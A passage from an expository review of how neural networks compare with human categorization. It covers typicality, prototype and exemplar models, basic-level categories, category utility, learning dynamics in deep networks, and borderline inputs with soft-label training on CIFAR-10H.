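If typicality affects networks as it affects people, networks should make more errors on atypical members. Saleh and colleagues tested five networks on photographs of unusual aeroplanes, boats, cars, chairs, motorbikes and sofas. The networks mislabelled 75% to 78% of them. Error rates were 44% to 52% on new photographs of typical objects and 31% to 39% on ImageNet's own test photographs. The new set of photographs explains part of the increase, but atypicality explains much more.

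People also find atypical objects harder to recognise, but the effect is larger in the networks, since Saleh and colleagues report that people recognised these objects correctly. VGG-19 made the fewest errors on the typical objects, but AlexNet, an older network that is weaker on ordinary photographs, made the fewest on the atypical ones. All five networks date from 2012 to 2014, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

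The same researchers tried to use typicality to improve AlexNet. They scored how typical each training image looked, regardless of its category, and weighted some images more heavily in the loss. Accuracy on atypical test images rose from 65.2% to 68.6% when they favoured typical images, to 70.7% when they favoured atypical ones, and to 71.5% when they favoured both extremes. When they scored typicality separately for each category, favouring typical images worked better than favouring atypical ones. The gains show that typicality scores contain useful information, but they don't support the idea that networks, like people, learn a category best from its typical members.

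### Dot patterns in three networks

Researchers can also look for prototypes without asking for ratings. Posner and Keele did this with dot patterns, testing people on originals they had never seen. Van Maldegem, van de Ven and colleagues repeated the experiment with AlexNet, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 in *Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). All three networks had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and this training stood in for people's earlier visual experience.

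The researchers made six categories of nine-dot patterns, each with an original and several distortions. They trained the networks on three categories at a time, in all 20 combinations. They trained each network on four strong distortions per category until it sorted them all correctly in two consecutive passes. They then tested it on the training patterns, the originals, and new mild and strong distortions.

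None of the networks matched the human results. People showed no significant difference in accuracy between the originals and the practised patterns, but all three networks did. The networks had just sorted every practised pattern correctly, so they almost certainly did worse on the originals. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 were still more accurate on the originals than on new distortions, which Van Maldegem and his co-authors describe as a possible weak bias towards prototypes. ResNet-18 performed about equally well on the originals and the new mild distortions.

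The difference from people may be smaller than it looks. Twelve of the human comparisons between originals and practised patterns were ties, which the statistical test ignores, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people did equally well on both. The networks also learned at very different speeds. People averaged 37.5 errors before learning the patterns, compared with 34.7 for AlexNet, 9.6 for DenseNet-121 and 6.5 for ResNet-18. Even a perfect match with people would not have shown that the networks store an average, because an exemplar model also does well on the originals. Van Maldegem and colleagues suggest that a mixture of the two accounts may fit the networks best.

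### Prototype and exemplar models with network features

Researchers have also used networks to test theories of how people categorize. They take a network's features as the coordinates of each photograph, put them into a prototype formula or an exemplar formula, and see which better predicts how people sort the photographs. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, found that such models could predict people's choices nearly as well as the reliability of those choices allows.

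The same three researchers then collected more than 500,000 choices, about 50 for each of 10,000 photographs. In their 2019 preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, they reported that prototype models outperformed exemplar models. In the version published in 2020, they claim only that the two perform comparably. Both results differ from those of laboratory studies with simple stimuli, in which exemplar models usually performed better.

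This doesn't necessarily mean that people store prototypes of natural categories. A classifier's training pushes the features of each category together, and if all nₖ remembered members of category k sit at the class mean, the exemplar formula reduces to a prototype formula:

Σ exp(−c · d(x, xᵢ)) = nₖ · exp(−c · d(x, μₖ))

The two models then make the same predictions for categories of equal size. Features of photographs outside the training set are more spread out, so the match is only approximate. But when each category forms one compact group, the feature space will favour the prototype model, or at least leave the exemplar model with little advantage. A category with two separate groups, like the lengths 1, 2, 8 and 9 in the earlier example, would be a better test of which model fits, as long as the network's features keep the groups apart.

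### Vision-language models and human perceptual space

A classifier's features may not be the best ones for explaining human judgements. Simkova (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to judge the similarity of 100 photographs of scenes. Models trained to map photographs onto a language model's representations of text explained the judgements better than models trained on category labels.

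Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, studied models that take images and text as input and answer in text. They used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological categories, and asked each model to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. They then used multidimensional scaling to represent the rocks as points in an eight-dimensional space, placing rocks farther apart the less similar the model had rated them. They built similar spaces from the features of CLIP and of ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier.

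The researchers rotated, shifted and stretched each model's space to match the human dimensions as closely as possible. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation with the human dimension was 0.93 for lightness and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for the range from red to green. The red-green correlation rose to 0.80 with ten dimensions instead of eight, which suggests that GPT-4o's ratings did reflect colour, but that eight dimensions could not hold all the information. For ResNet-50, the correlations were 0.69 for lightness and 0.01 for red to green. The fitting procedure guarantees some agreement, but ResNet-50's red-green result shows that it can't produce a match when the information is missing.

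The researchers also fed each space into Nosofsky's exemplar model to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories. They then repeated the test with five extra dimensions that people had rated and with adjustable weights on all dimensions. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each version explained.

| Source of the space | Eight dimensions | With extra dimensions and weights |
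|---|---|---|
| Human similarity ratings | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o (better of two prompts) | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| CLIP | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

Spaces from two of the models thus predicted human choices better than a space from human ratings did. Sanders and colleagues think the models' ratings are a less noisy version of human ones. This is plausible, because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, and the advantage nearly disappears once the extra dimensions are included. But the test used one kind of object and only an exemplar model, so it doesn't show whether a prototype model would have done as well. The researchers also caution that the models may rely on different visual details than people do, even where the dimensions match.

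### What a correlation with human ratings can show

A network's scores can agree with typicality ratings for reasons unrelated to typicality. Suppose typical teapots usually stand on plain tables and odd ones appear in cluttered shops. If a network gives cluttered photographs lower scores, its scores will agree with people's ratings of teapots even if they don't depend on the teapots' shape. Pose can have the same effect. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that even the best models can fail when an object's pose, lighting or background changes. Lake and his co-authors limited this problem by using standard views of single objects, but did not put every object on the same background.

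Surface texture is another possible cause of the match between networks' and people's judgments. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on 20 photographs of glass figurines, nearly all on plain backgrounds. People could name the objects, but neither network labeled any of them correctly. A network that relies this heavily on texture might match people's judgments of ordinary objects only because the typical ones have the usual texture.

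The number of training images also matters. People rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat did the opposite. Lake et al. point out that ImageNet contains surprisingly few photographs of bed pillows. The network's ratings seem to follow how often each kind of pillow appears in the training images, and frequency could also drive its ratings in categories where the most common kinds are the ones people find most typical.

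If researchers measure a possible cause, they can estimate how much of the agreement remains without it. Let r_HN be the correlation between human ratings and network scores, and let r_HB and r_NB be the correlations of each with the plainness of the background. The correlation with background held constant is

r_HN·B = (r_HN − r_HB · r_NB) / √((1 − r_HB²)(1 − r_NB²))

If r_HN is 0.67, r_HB is 0.7 and r_NB is 0.8, the result is only 0.26. ImageNet-X could supply the measurements, since it contains human annotations of sixteen ways that photographs of an object vary. An experiment would be more convincing, because a calculation can only adjust for causes that researchers have measured. They could photograph each teapot in the same pose, place it on every background, and check whether the network still ranks the teapots as people do. To test the effect of frequency, they could retrain the network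 with more bed pillows and see whether its ranking changes.

Rank correlations also ignore differences in how high the ratings are overall. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), people and vision-language models saw a photograph while rating how strongly words evoke a mental image. The photographs raised the models' ratings more than people's, but the models' rank agreement with people could still improve. A model can therefore order items correctly while being much more sensitive than people to incidental details in a picture.

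Even with all these controls, a network and a person could rank images identically and still have different prototypes. Suppose four images lie at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 along some dimension. Prototypes at 0 and −10 both give that order of typicality. But a fifth image at −6 would be the least typical of the five for the prototype at 0 and the most typical for the prototype at −10.

The bananas in Lake and his co-authors' study come close to a test of this kind, because some were greener than the ideal and others riper. People preferred yellow bananas without spots, but OverFeat rated a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly. The correlation between OverFeat's ratings and people's was 0.82 for bananas, the highest of the eight categories, even though the two sets of ratings seem to differ on what the best banana looks like.

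## Basic-level categories in learned representations

Most people shown a photograph of a beagle will call it a "dog" rather than a "beagle" or an "animal". Psychologists call this preferred middle level of a taxonomy the basic level. It is distinct from typicality, which ranks the members of a single category.

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defines the basic level as the most inclusive level at which a category meets four criteria: its members share many attributes, people handle them with similar movements, they have similar shapes, and people can recognise an average of those shapes. Chairs meet all four criteria, but furniture does not, because chairs and lamps have little in common and their averaged outline looks like neither. Kitchen chairs also resemble one another, but "chair" is the basic level because it is more inclusive.

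To measure shared attributes, Rosch and her co-authors gave 200 students object names, such as tool, hammer and claw hammer, from nine taxonomies and asked them to list attributes. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. The basic level is harder to identify for living things. Rosch and her co-authors chose oak, trout and eagle as candidate basic categories, with tree, fish and bird above them, whereas *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* treats "bird" as basic.

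### Category utility

Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, turned the idea into a formula after showing why two simpler measures fail. Cue validity, P(c | f), is the probability that an item with feature f belongs to category c. It can never fall as a category widens, since a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird. Category validity, P(f | c), is the probability that a member of c has feature f. It tends to be highest for the narrowest category, since a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general. Rosch and colleagues had summed cue validities over all of a category's attributes, and pointed out that this sum is not a probability and need not be highest for the widest category.

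Corter and Gluck instead measure how much a category helps someone guess an item's features. Suppose a share P(f) of all items have feature f, and a person guesses "yes" equally often. The person then correctly attributes the feature to an item with probability P(f)². Once the person knows that the item belongs to c, the probability becomes P(f | c)². The utility of the category is the total gain over all features, multiplied by how often the category comes up:

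CU(c) = P(c) · Σ_f [ P(f | c)² − P(f)² ]

The table describes an imaginary small world with equal numbers of robins, sparrows, trout, salmon, oaks, maples, roses and tulips. It shows the share of each category that has each of five features.

| Feature | Everything | Animal | Bird | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feathers | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wings | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
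| Beak | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Red breast | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Share of the world, P(c) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Category utility | 0 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

For "bird", the gain is 0.75 for moving, 0.94 for each of the next three features and 0.23 for the red breast. The total is 3.80, and a quarter of that is 0.95. "Robin" allows slightly better guesses than "bird" but comes up half as often, while "animal" comes up twice as often but is little help in guessing feathers or beaks.

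The result depends on which features someone chooses to record, and this list favours birds because it leaves out fins and roots. Suppose instead that all animals share one feature and all plants share another, that birds, fish, trees and flowers each have three of their own, and that each of the eight kinds has one of its own. The utilities become 0.69 for "animal", 0.78 for "bird" and 0.45 for "robin", so the middle level still has the highest utility. But if animals and plants each have two shared features instead of one, "animal" has a higher utility than "bird", at 0.94 compared with 0.91.

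Category utility does well on artificial categories, where experimenters control the features. Murphy and Smith (1982) taught people nonsense names for invented objects at three levels. People confirmed membership fastest at the middle level, then at the top level. *Machine Generalization and Human Categorization* (2013) reports that average category utility ranks the three levels in the same order as people's speeds, whereas cue validity is highest at the top level. The success depends on the version of the formula, because a variant that scores the division between a category and everything outside it scores the top and middle levels equally.

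The nonsense names also help to separate the effect of the features from the effect of the words. In English, basic-level words tend to be short, common and learned early, and any of these could make them quicker to use. Invented names remove those advantages, yet the middle level is still the quickest to use. Corter and Gluck conclude that the pattern of features is enough to produce the effect, and they suspect that useful categories acquire short, common names because they are useful. Other researchers have found basic-level effects for events and sounds too, according to *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019).

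### Three claims about networks

Saying that a neural network has basic-level categories could mean that it learns broad distinctions before fine ones, that its features cluster best at a middle level, or that it names things at the basic level. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A network might learn to tell animals from vehicles before it learns to tell beagles from bassets, but still end up with features that cluster by breed. It might also cluster images by breed but label them all "dog" because the captions in its training data used that word.

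Neural collapse makes clustering particularly hard to interpret, because it produces one tight cluster for each label, whatever the level of the labels. A network trained on dog photographs labeled by breed forms a cluster for each breed, but it forms a single cluster if the same photographs are all labeled "dog". Neither result shows that the network found a natural level by itself.

### Why broad distinctions come first

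In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived the order of learning for a very simple network. It receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as "can fly". It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them, so its prediction is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x identifies the item. A single layer could compute the same function, but two layers learn it in a different way.

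The first step is to tabulate how often each property occurs with each item. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this table Σ into separate patterns, or modes:

Σ = Σ_α s_α · u_α · v_αᵀ

Each mode α has a list v_α with one number per item, a list u_α with one number per property, and a strength s_α. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates animals from plants. Its item list is positive for the canary and salmon and negative for the oak and rose, and its property list is positive for "can move" and negative for "has roots". Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

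If the starting weights are small, the inputs are uncorrelated and learning is slow, the network learns each mode almost independently of the others. A mode that starts at size ε grows along an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s · exp(2st/τ) / ( exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/ε )

Here ε is the initial size of the mode, not an attack budget, and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The time the network needs to bring the mode within ε of its full strength is approximately

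t ≈ (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.01, the network learns a mode of strength 3 in τ · ln(300)/3, or about 1.9τ, and a mode of strength 1 in τ · ln(100), or about 4.6τ. When it has finished learning the stronger mode, the weaker one is at only 31% of its full strength. In a network with one layer of weights, the time is τ · ln(s/ε), which is 5.7τ for the stronger mode and 4.6τ for the weaker one. The stronger mode is then no longer learned first, so the order depends on depth as well as on the data.

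Saxe and his co-authors next generated items from a branching tree. Each property passes down the tree and has a small chance of switching between present and absent at every branch. They proved that broader distinctions in such data always have larger strengths, so a deep network learns them first. Partway through training, the network has learned what animals have in common but can't yet tell a canary from a salmon, so it temporarily makes a mistake: its prediction that the salmon can fly rises before it falls. The researchers compare this to young children who believe that worms have bones.

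The same modes give a definition of typicality. If oᵢₘ is the value of property m for item i, and P is the number of items, then

typicality of item i: vᵢ = (1/(P·s)) · Σₘ uₘ · oᵢₘ

prototype value of property m: uₘ = (1/(P·s)) · Σᵢ vᵢ · oᵢₘ

An item is typical to the extent that its properties match the prototype, and the prototype is an average of the items weighted by their typicality. The decomposition determines both at once, so the definitions are not circular. The network's response along a mode is larger for more typical items, which is consistent with people responding faster to typical items.

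The prototype for distinguishing birds from fish gives fish negative weights, whereas a class mean counts every bird equally and leaves out everything else. In this respect the prototype behaves more like a classifier's weight vector. The most typical bird is therefore the one farthest from the fish, rather than the one nearest the average bird. A penguin would score low partly because it swims.

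### Why this does not produce a basic level

The theory explains why a network learns broad distinctions first, but not why the middle level would be best. Saxe and colleagues define the coherence of a category as the strength of its mode, which is always greatest at the top level in their tree-shaped data. In the eight-kind world with the fuller list of features, category utility favors the middle level, with "bird" scoring higher than "animal". But the mode strengths, taking the table's numbers as they stand, are 3.3 for animals against plants, 2.6 for birds against fish and 1 for robins against sparrows. With ε = 0.01, the network therefore learns the top-level distinction first, in about 1.8τ, followed by the other two in about 2.1τ and 4.6τ.

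Saxe and colleagues show that a middle level can gain the advantage if items in neighbouring categories have opposite properties, so that their similarity is negative. Suppose two items have a similarity of 0.8 if both are birds or both are fish, b if one is a bird and the other a fish, and 0 if one is an animal and the other a plant. With two kinds in each group, the squared strengths, up to a common scale, are

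animals against plants: 1 + 0.8 + 2b

birds against fish: 1 + 0.8 − 2b

If b is 0.2, these are 2.2 and 1.4, so the broad distinction is stronger. If b is −0.2, the values swap. The birds-against-fish mode is therefore stronger only when a robin has less in common with a trout than with an oak. That condition is hard for real animals to meet, so this mechanism seems unlikely to explain most human basic-level effects. The researchers note that those effects usually come from naming tasks with older children and adults, while evidence for broad-to-fine learning comes from infants who can't yet speak, so both findings can be true of people.

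### The order of learning in image classifiers

Real classifiers are nonlinear and learn from pixels, but they also learn broad distinctions early. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained several networks on the 1,000 ImageNet categories and tracked their accuracy on broader ones. They used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings by kind, to sort the categories into three groups: artefacts (522 categories), animals (398) and others (80). The networks never received these broad labels. A network that called a beagle a husky still counted as correct at the broad level, because both are animals.

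Three broad groups are easier to guess than 1,000 narrow ones, so the researchers needed a control. They made three random groups of the same sizes and compared how quickly a network approached its best accuracy on each set. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy after 6 passes through the training data on the WordNet groups and after 64 on the random groups. Its final accuracy was 97.7% on the WordNet groups and 87.6% on the random ones. The early success therefore depends on which categories are grouped together, not only on the number of groups. The researchers found the same pattern in a vision transformer, two other convolutional networks and a text classifier.

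They suggest that animals share many simple visual features, so the network gets far more practice with those than with the features of any one breed. They also tested whether the early layers learn the broad groups and the later layers the narrow ones, but found no support for this, because the later layers were better at both.

To track the broad structure in the features, the researchers correlated distances between categories in the network's features with distances in WordNet. In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly during the first 5 passes through the training data, peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. The decline fits neural collapse, in which the class means become equally spaced. The amount of taxonomic structure a researcher finds in a classifier therefore depends on when training stopped.

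None of this is evidence that a middle level of categories is special. When Malashin and colleagues divided the categories into more and smaller groups, the networks generally took longer to learn them. If networks learned basic-level categories such as "dog" and "chair" first, they should have learned some intermediate division faster than the broadest one.

### Training on basic-level labels

Basic-level labels might still help a network that doesn't learn basic-level categories without them. Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, trained AlexNet on these labels before training it on the usual 1,000 categories. They asked online workers to sort 1,860 ImageNet categories into subordinate, basic and superordinate ones, and settled some disagreements themselves. The resulting 308 basic categories were at different heights in ImageNet's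 tree ("wolf" at 2, "dog" at 5 and "fish" at 9), so researchers can't find the basic level by cutting the tree at a fixed height.

The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the correct category was among the network's five highest scores.

| Training before the final 400,000 steps | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.13% |
| 400,000 steps on the same 1,000 categories | 81.16% |
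| 400,000 steps on 305 other categories from the tree | 81.17% |
| 400,000 steps on the 308 basic categories | 81.48% |
| The same, also reusing the basic categories' weight vectors | 82.14% |

The reported gain is 2 percentage points, but about half of it comes from extra training of any kind. Features learned from basic-level labels added only 0.3 points over those learned from the other categories. The remaining 0.7 came from the last layer, where Wang and Cottrell started all 118 kinds of dog from the weight vector for "dog". A general dog prototype, in the weight-vector sense, thus seems to be a useful starting point for learning breeds. But the differences are small, and the researchers report only one accuracy for each network. They also did not test starting with broader categories, such as "animal" and "vehicle", so the experiment can't show that the basic level is the best place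 to start.

Wang and Cottrell changed the level of the labels between two stages of training. But a child may hear the same animal called both "dog" and "dalmatian" from the start. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) concerns labels that, like these, cover several levels of a taxonomy.

### Naming by vision-language models

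A model that answers in free text can name an object at any level, whereas an ordinary classifier's label list fixes the level for each image. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo. They used 28,250 photographs, 50 from each of 565 categories in Ecoset, an image collection built around common concrete nouns. They asked each model to describe the main subject in as few words as possible, then checked whether the answer contained the category's name.

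| Prompt | Llama 3.2 Vision | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 17,030 (60%) | 14,766 (52%) |
| Request to answer as an expert | 15,380 (54%) | 13,901 (49%) |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer the basic level, as people do. They relate the drop under the expert prompt to Tanaka and Taylor's (1991) research on human experts, which they cite as evidence that the most informative categories are narrower for experts than for other people. Both models used the category name more often for living things than for other objects, and the researchers link this to a human tendency to give artefacts more specific names.

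Word matching is a rough way to measure level. "Kitchen chair" contains "chair", so it would count as basic although it is a subordinate name. A synonym or a recognition error would count as a failure to use the basic level. The expert prompt also told the model to name its profession twice before describing the picture, and answers could be no longer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some descriptions may have been cut off before the object's name. Since the researchers did not count subordinate names separately, the drop doesn't show that the models moved to a narrower level.

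The 50% baseline is also open to dispute, because a model could use basic names more often than names at either of the other two levels and still use them in only 40% of its answers. Sawyer and colleagues reason that people use basic names most often, so a model with the same preference should use them more than half the time. Free text also has no obvious chance rate. Comparing the model with people naming the same photographs would have been more informative than any fixed threshold.

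The published test statistics are wrong too. For two proportions p₁ and p₂ from samples of n₁ and n₂ images, with p the proportion in both samples combined, the statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

For Llama, the counts give a z of about 14 for the effect of the expert prompt and about 7 for living things against other objects, where Sawyer and colleagues report 77 and 38. For Molmo, the counts give about 7 and 4, where they report 17 and 30. The lower values are all still far beyond what chance would produce if every answer were independent.

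However, the answers are not independent. Both prompts used the same photographs, so their results should be compared with a test for matched pairs. The comparison of living things with other objects also uses only 204 and 361 category names, respectively, with 50 photographs for each name. At the extreme, if Llama treated all 50 photographs of a category alike, its z of 7 would shrink to about 1. The true value lies between the two, so the difference between living things and other objects is less certain than a z of 7 would indicate.

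A model's preference for basic-level words is also weak evidence of how well it handles more specific categories. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers and several language models to list kinds of 187 everyday things, and the models' answers matched people's poorly. Even the model that was best at producing real examples invented some, such as a "red California fir".

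### Image structure or human labels

A vision-language model could learn basic-level naming from the words in its training data alone. People usually write "dog" under a picture of a dog, and a model that imitates captions will do the same even if its image features have no special middle level. Using Ecoset makes this harder to rule out, because its builders selected categories partly by how often people use their names. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that word frequency may have affected their results. A direct test would train two models on the same photographs, one with captions that say "dog" and one with captions that say "beagle". If the basic level came from the images, the second model's features should still show some preference for "dog", whatever word the model used.

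*Hypernym Bias* provides better evidence that images themselves contain broad distinctions. Its networks learned to separate animals from artefacts early in training, without labels for either category. But they were trained on 1,000 narrower labels, which determined which differences between photographs mattered for classification.

Saxe and colleagues' network needs no category names at all. In one test, they hid three categories in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and the network found them from the properties alone. A category covering K₀ of the N₀ items and K_f of the N_f properties is learnable when

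C = [ (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ] · K₀K_f / √(N₀N_f) > 1

where p is the chance that a member has one of the category's properties, and q is the chance of any property elsewhere in the table. If the term in square brackets equals 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a C of 1.26 and the network can learn it. One of 30 items and 30 properties has a C of 0.71 and is lost in the noise. Names are therefore unnecessary for learning a category, at least in this setting. But someone still has to supply the properties, and a list with entries such as "can fly" already contains much of what people consider important about animals.

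Learning from images without labels removes that help, but the resulting groups may not match the ones people name. Zhang and colleagues' network, for example, had two areas for the digit 1. With photographs, a network might separate dogs on grass from dogs indoors before it separated dogs from cats.

A researcher could look for a basic level in such a network by comparing how tightly and distinctly its features cluster by animal, by dog and by breed, then checking whether the level with the clearest clusters is the one people use. The choice of photographs would still matter. If the collectors searched for "dog" and "chair", they would have gathered many clear views of dogs and chairs, and human categories would have shaped the data before training began.

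## Borderline, atypical and unfamiliar inputs

Photographs found by searching for "dog" or "chair" mostly show clear members of those categories and leave out many inputs that are hard to classify. A borderline input is one that informed people disagree about or hesitate to label, such as a tomato when they are sorting fruit from vegetables. An atypical input certainly belongs to its category but is an unusual member, like a penguin among birds. An unfamiliar input is unlike the training data of every class, such as a photograph of a bicycle given to a network trained only on cats and dogs. These descriptions can overlap. A hairless dog is atypical to people, and it may also be unfamiliar to a network whose training photographs all show animals with fur.

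Uncertainty about a label can come from the input or from the model. If a blurred photograph might show either a cat or a dog, the picture lacks the information needed to decide, and a network trained on a million more photographs should still be uncertain. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The picture of the bicycle is clear, but the network hasn't learned about bicycles. This is epistemic uncertainty, and suitable training data would remove it.

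### What a softmax output leaves out

The earlier example, with the dog mean at (1, 0) and the cat mean at (−1, 0), shows why a softmax output can't separate these cases. The probability of "dog" depends only on the first feature, so it doesn't measure how far an input lies from both means.

| Input | Features | Distance from nearest mean | Share of that category at least as far out | Probability of "dog" |
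|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | (0, 0) | 1 | 61% | 0.5 |
| Atypical | (4, 0) | 3 | 1 in 90 | 0.9997 |
| Unfamiliar | (0, 5) | 5.1 | 1 in 440,000 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar | (5, 5) | 6.4 | 1 in 800 million | 0.99995 |

The inputs at (0, 0) and (0, 5) both get a probability of 0.5. The input at (0, 0) is closer to the dog mean than most dogs are, and it is hard to classify only because an ordinary cat could have the same features. Hardly any dog or cat has the features (0, 5). A rule that rejected every input with a probability near 0.5 would reject both, but it would miss (5, 5), which is even farther from anything in the training data.

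The distance to the nearest mean does separate (0, 0) from (0, 5), so a developer who wants to know which kind of doubt applies needs that distance, or something similar, as well as the probability. But the distance can also mislead, because a network learns features that distinguish the categories it was trained on. A network for cats and dogs may discard whatever makes a bicycle different from both, and the bicycle's features could then be close to one of the means.

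### Vague boundaries in conceptual spaces

Philosophers and psychologists study borderline cases under the name of vagueness. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) reviews some of the evidence. When William Labov showed people drawings of cups, mugs and bowls, they named the typical shapes consistently but disagreed about the ones in between, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. In another study, people sorted the same items twice, a few weeks apart, and often contradicted their own earlier answers on borderline cases such as the tomato. Differences between people in how they use a word therefore don't fully explain the disagreement.

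In *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, Gärdenfors treats categorization as a problem in geometry. A conceptual space has a dimension for each quality, such as hue or size, and a measure of distance. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) explains that a natural category is a convex region of this space, so any point between two members is also a member. The prototype is the centre of the region, and members are more typical the closer they are to it. A set of prototypes can also define the categories, because assigning every point to the nearest prototype divides the space into convex regions. Mathematicians call this division a Voronoi diagram, and a nearest-mean classifier uses the same assignment rule.

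*The Utility of Hedged Assertions in the Emergence of Shared Categorical Labels* (2016) points out that a Voronoi diagram gives each point exactly one label. The boundaries between categories have no thickness, so almost no points are borderline cases. In 2013, Douven, Decock, Dietz and Égré allowed for borderline cases by letting each category have several equally good prototypes. Each choice of one prototype per category produces a Voronoi diagram. A point is a clear case if all the diagrams give it the same label, and a borderline case otherwise.

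Suppose hues lie along a line, where any hue from 0 to 2 is a perfect red and any hue from 8 to 10 is a perfect orange. With prototypes at 0 and 8, the boundary falls at 4, and with prototypes at 2 and 10, it falls at 6. Hues below 4 are red and hues above 6 are orange whichever prototypes are chosen, while hues from 4 to 6 are borderline. The width of this thick boundary is half the combined width of the two sets of prototypes, so categories with a wider range of perfect examples have vaguer boundaries.

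Decock and Douven's *What is Graded Membership?* uses conceptual spaces to define degrees of membership. If a hue's degree of membership in red is the share of prototype choices that make it red, with all choices counted equally, then a hue of 5 is red to degree 0.5 and a hue of 4.5 to degree 0.875. One objection is that this definition still draws a sharp line, at 4, between clear and borderline reds. People don't seem to have a sharp line there either, a problem known as higher-order vagueness.

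There are other ways to soften a boundary. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) represents concepts such as "red" with fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. The 2016 study of hedged assertions follows Lawry and Tang, who define a concept by a prototype and a threshold distance, so regions can overlap or leave gaps. In the two-mean example, a threshold of 1.5 puts (0, 0) in both regions and (0, 5) in neither, a distinction that softmax misses. But it also excludes the atypical dog at (4, 0), and a threshold large enough to include that dog would also put an animal at the dog mean in the cat region.

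A classifier's decision boundary is thin, like the boundary in a Voronoi diagram. The softmax probability changes gradually across the boundary and so resembles a degree of membership, but the width of this transition need not reflect how vague the categories are. In the two-mean example, the probability of "dog" rises from 10% to 90% as the first feature goes from −1.1 to 1.1. Multiplying all the logits by 5 leaves every label the same but narrows that range to between −0.22 and 0.22. Long training with a single label per example keeps enlarging the logits, which tends to narrow the transition even where people find the boundary vague.

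A developer could make a thick boundary by training the same network several times and collecting the inputs on which the copies disagree. This resembles Douven and colleagues' construction, but the copies differ because of random starting weights and limited data, so their disagreement mostly reflects what they haven't learned. The copies might all output 50% for a truly ambiguous picture, in which case this method would miss it.

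### Training on people's disagreements

A more direct way to teach a network about borderline inputs is to show it how people's labels for them differ. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) reused the choices from the comparison of prototype and exemplar models, about 50 for each CIFAR-10 test image, and named the collection CIFAR-10H. Each participant labeled 200 images, choosing one of ten labels for each with no time limit.

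CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because low resolution makes people's answers vary. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a blurry picture shows, whereas people who argue over whether a tomato is a fruit can see the tomato clearly. Disagreement is also uncommon. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scores how uncertain each image's label is, based on people's answers, and more than 80% of the images score below 0.1. As classifiers become more accurate, a growing share of their remaining errors is on images with high scores.

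The shares of people choosing each category form a soft label, such as 60% cat and 40% dog. A hard label gives 100% to one category. With a soft label q, the cross-entropy loss becomes

loss = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

This is lowest when the network's probabilities p equal q, so training on the 60–40 image no longer pushes the probability of "cat" towards 100%.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of convolutional network on both kinds of label. On other CIFAR-10 images, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and reduced cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. They also tested the networks on ImageNet photographs of related things, counting a zebra as a "horse" and an ibex as a "deer". Soft labels raised accuracy on these from 49.4% to 51.4% and reduced cross-entropy from 2.9 to 1.8. They made the networks much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Peterson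 and colleagues also report that networks trained on soft labels were more resistant to adversarial attacks.

Artificial soft labels matched people's uncertainty less well. One kind came from mixup, a method that blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. Another gave every image in a category the same average distribution. So the benefit depends partly on information about which images people find ambiguous.

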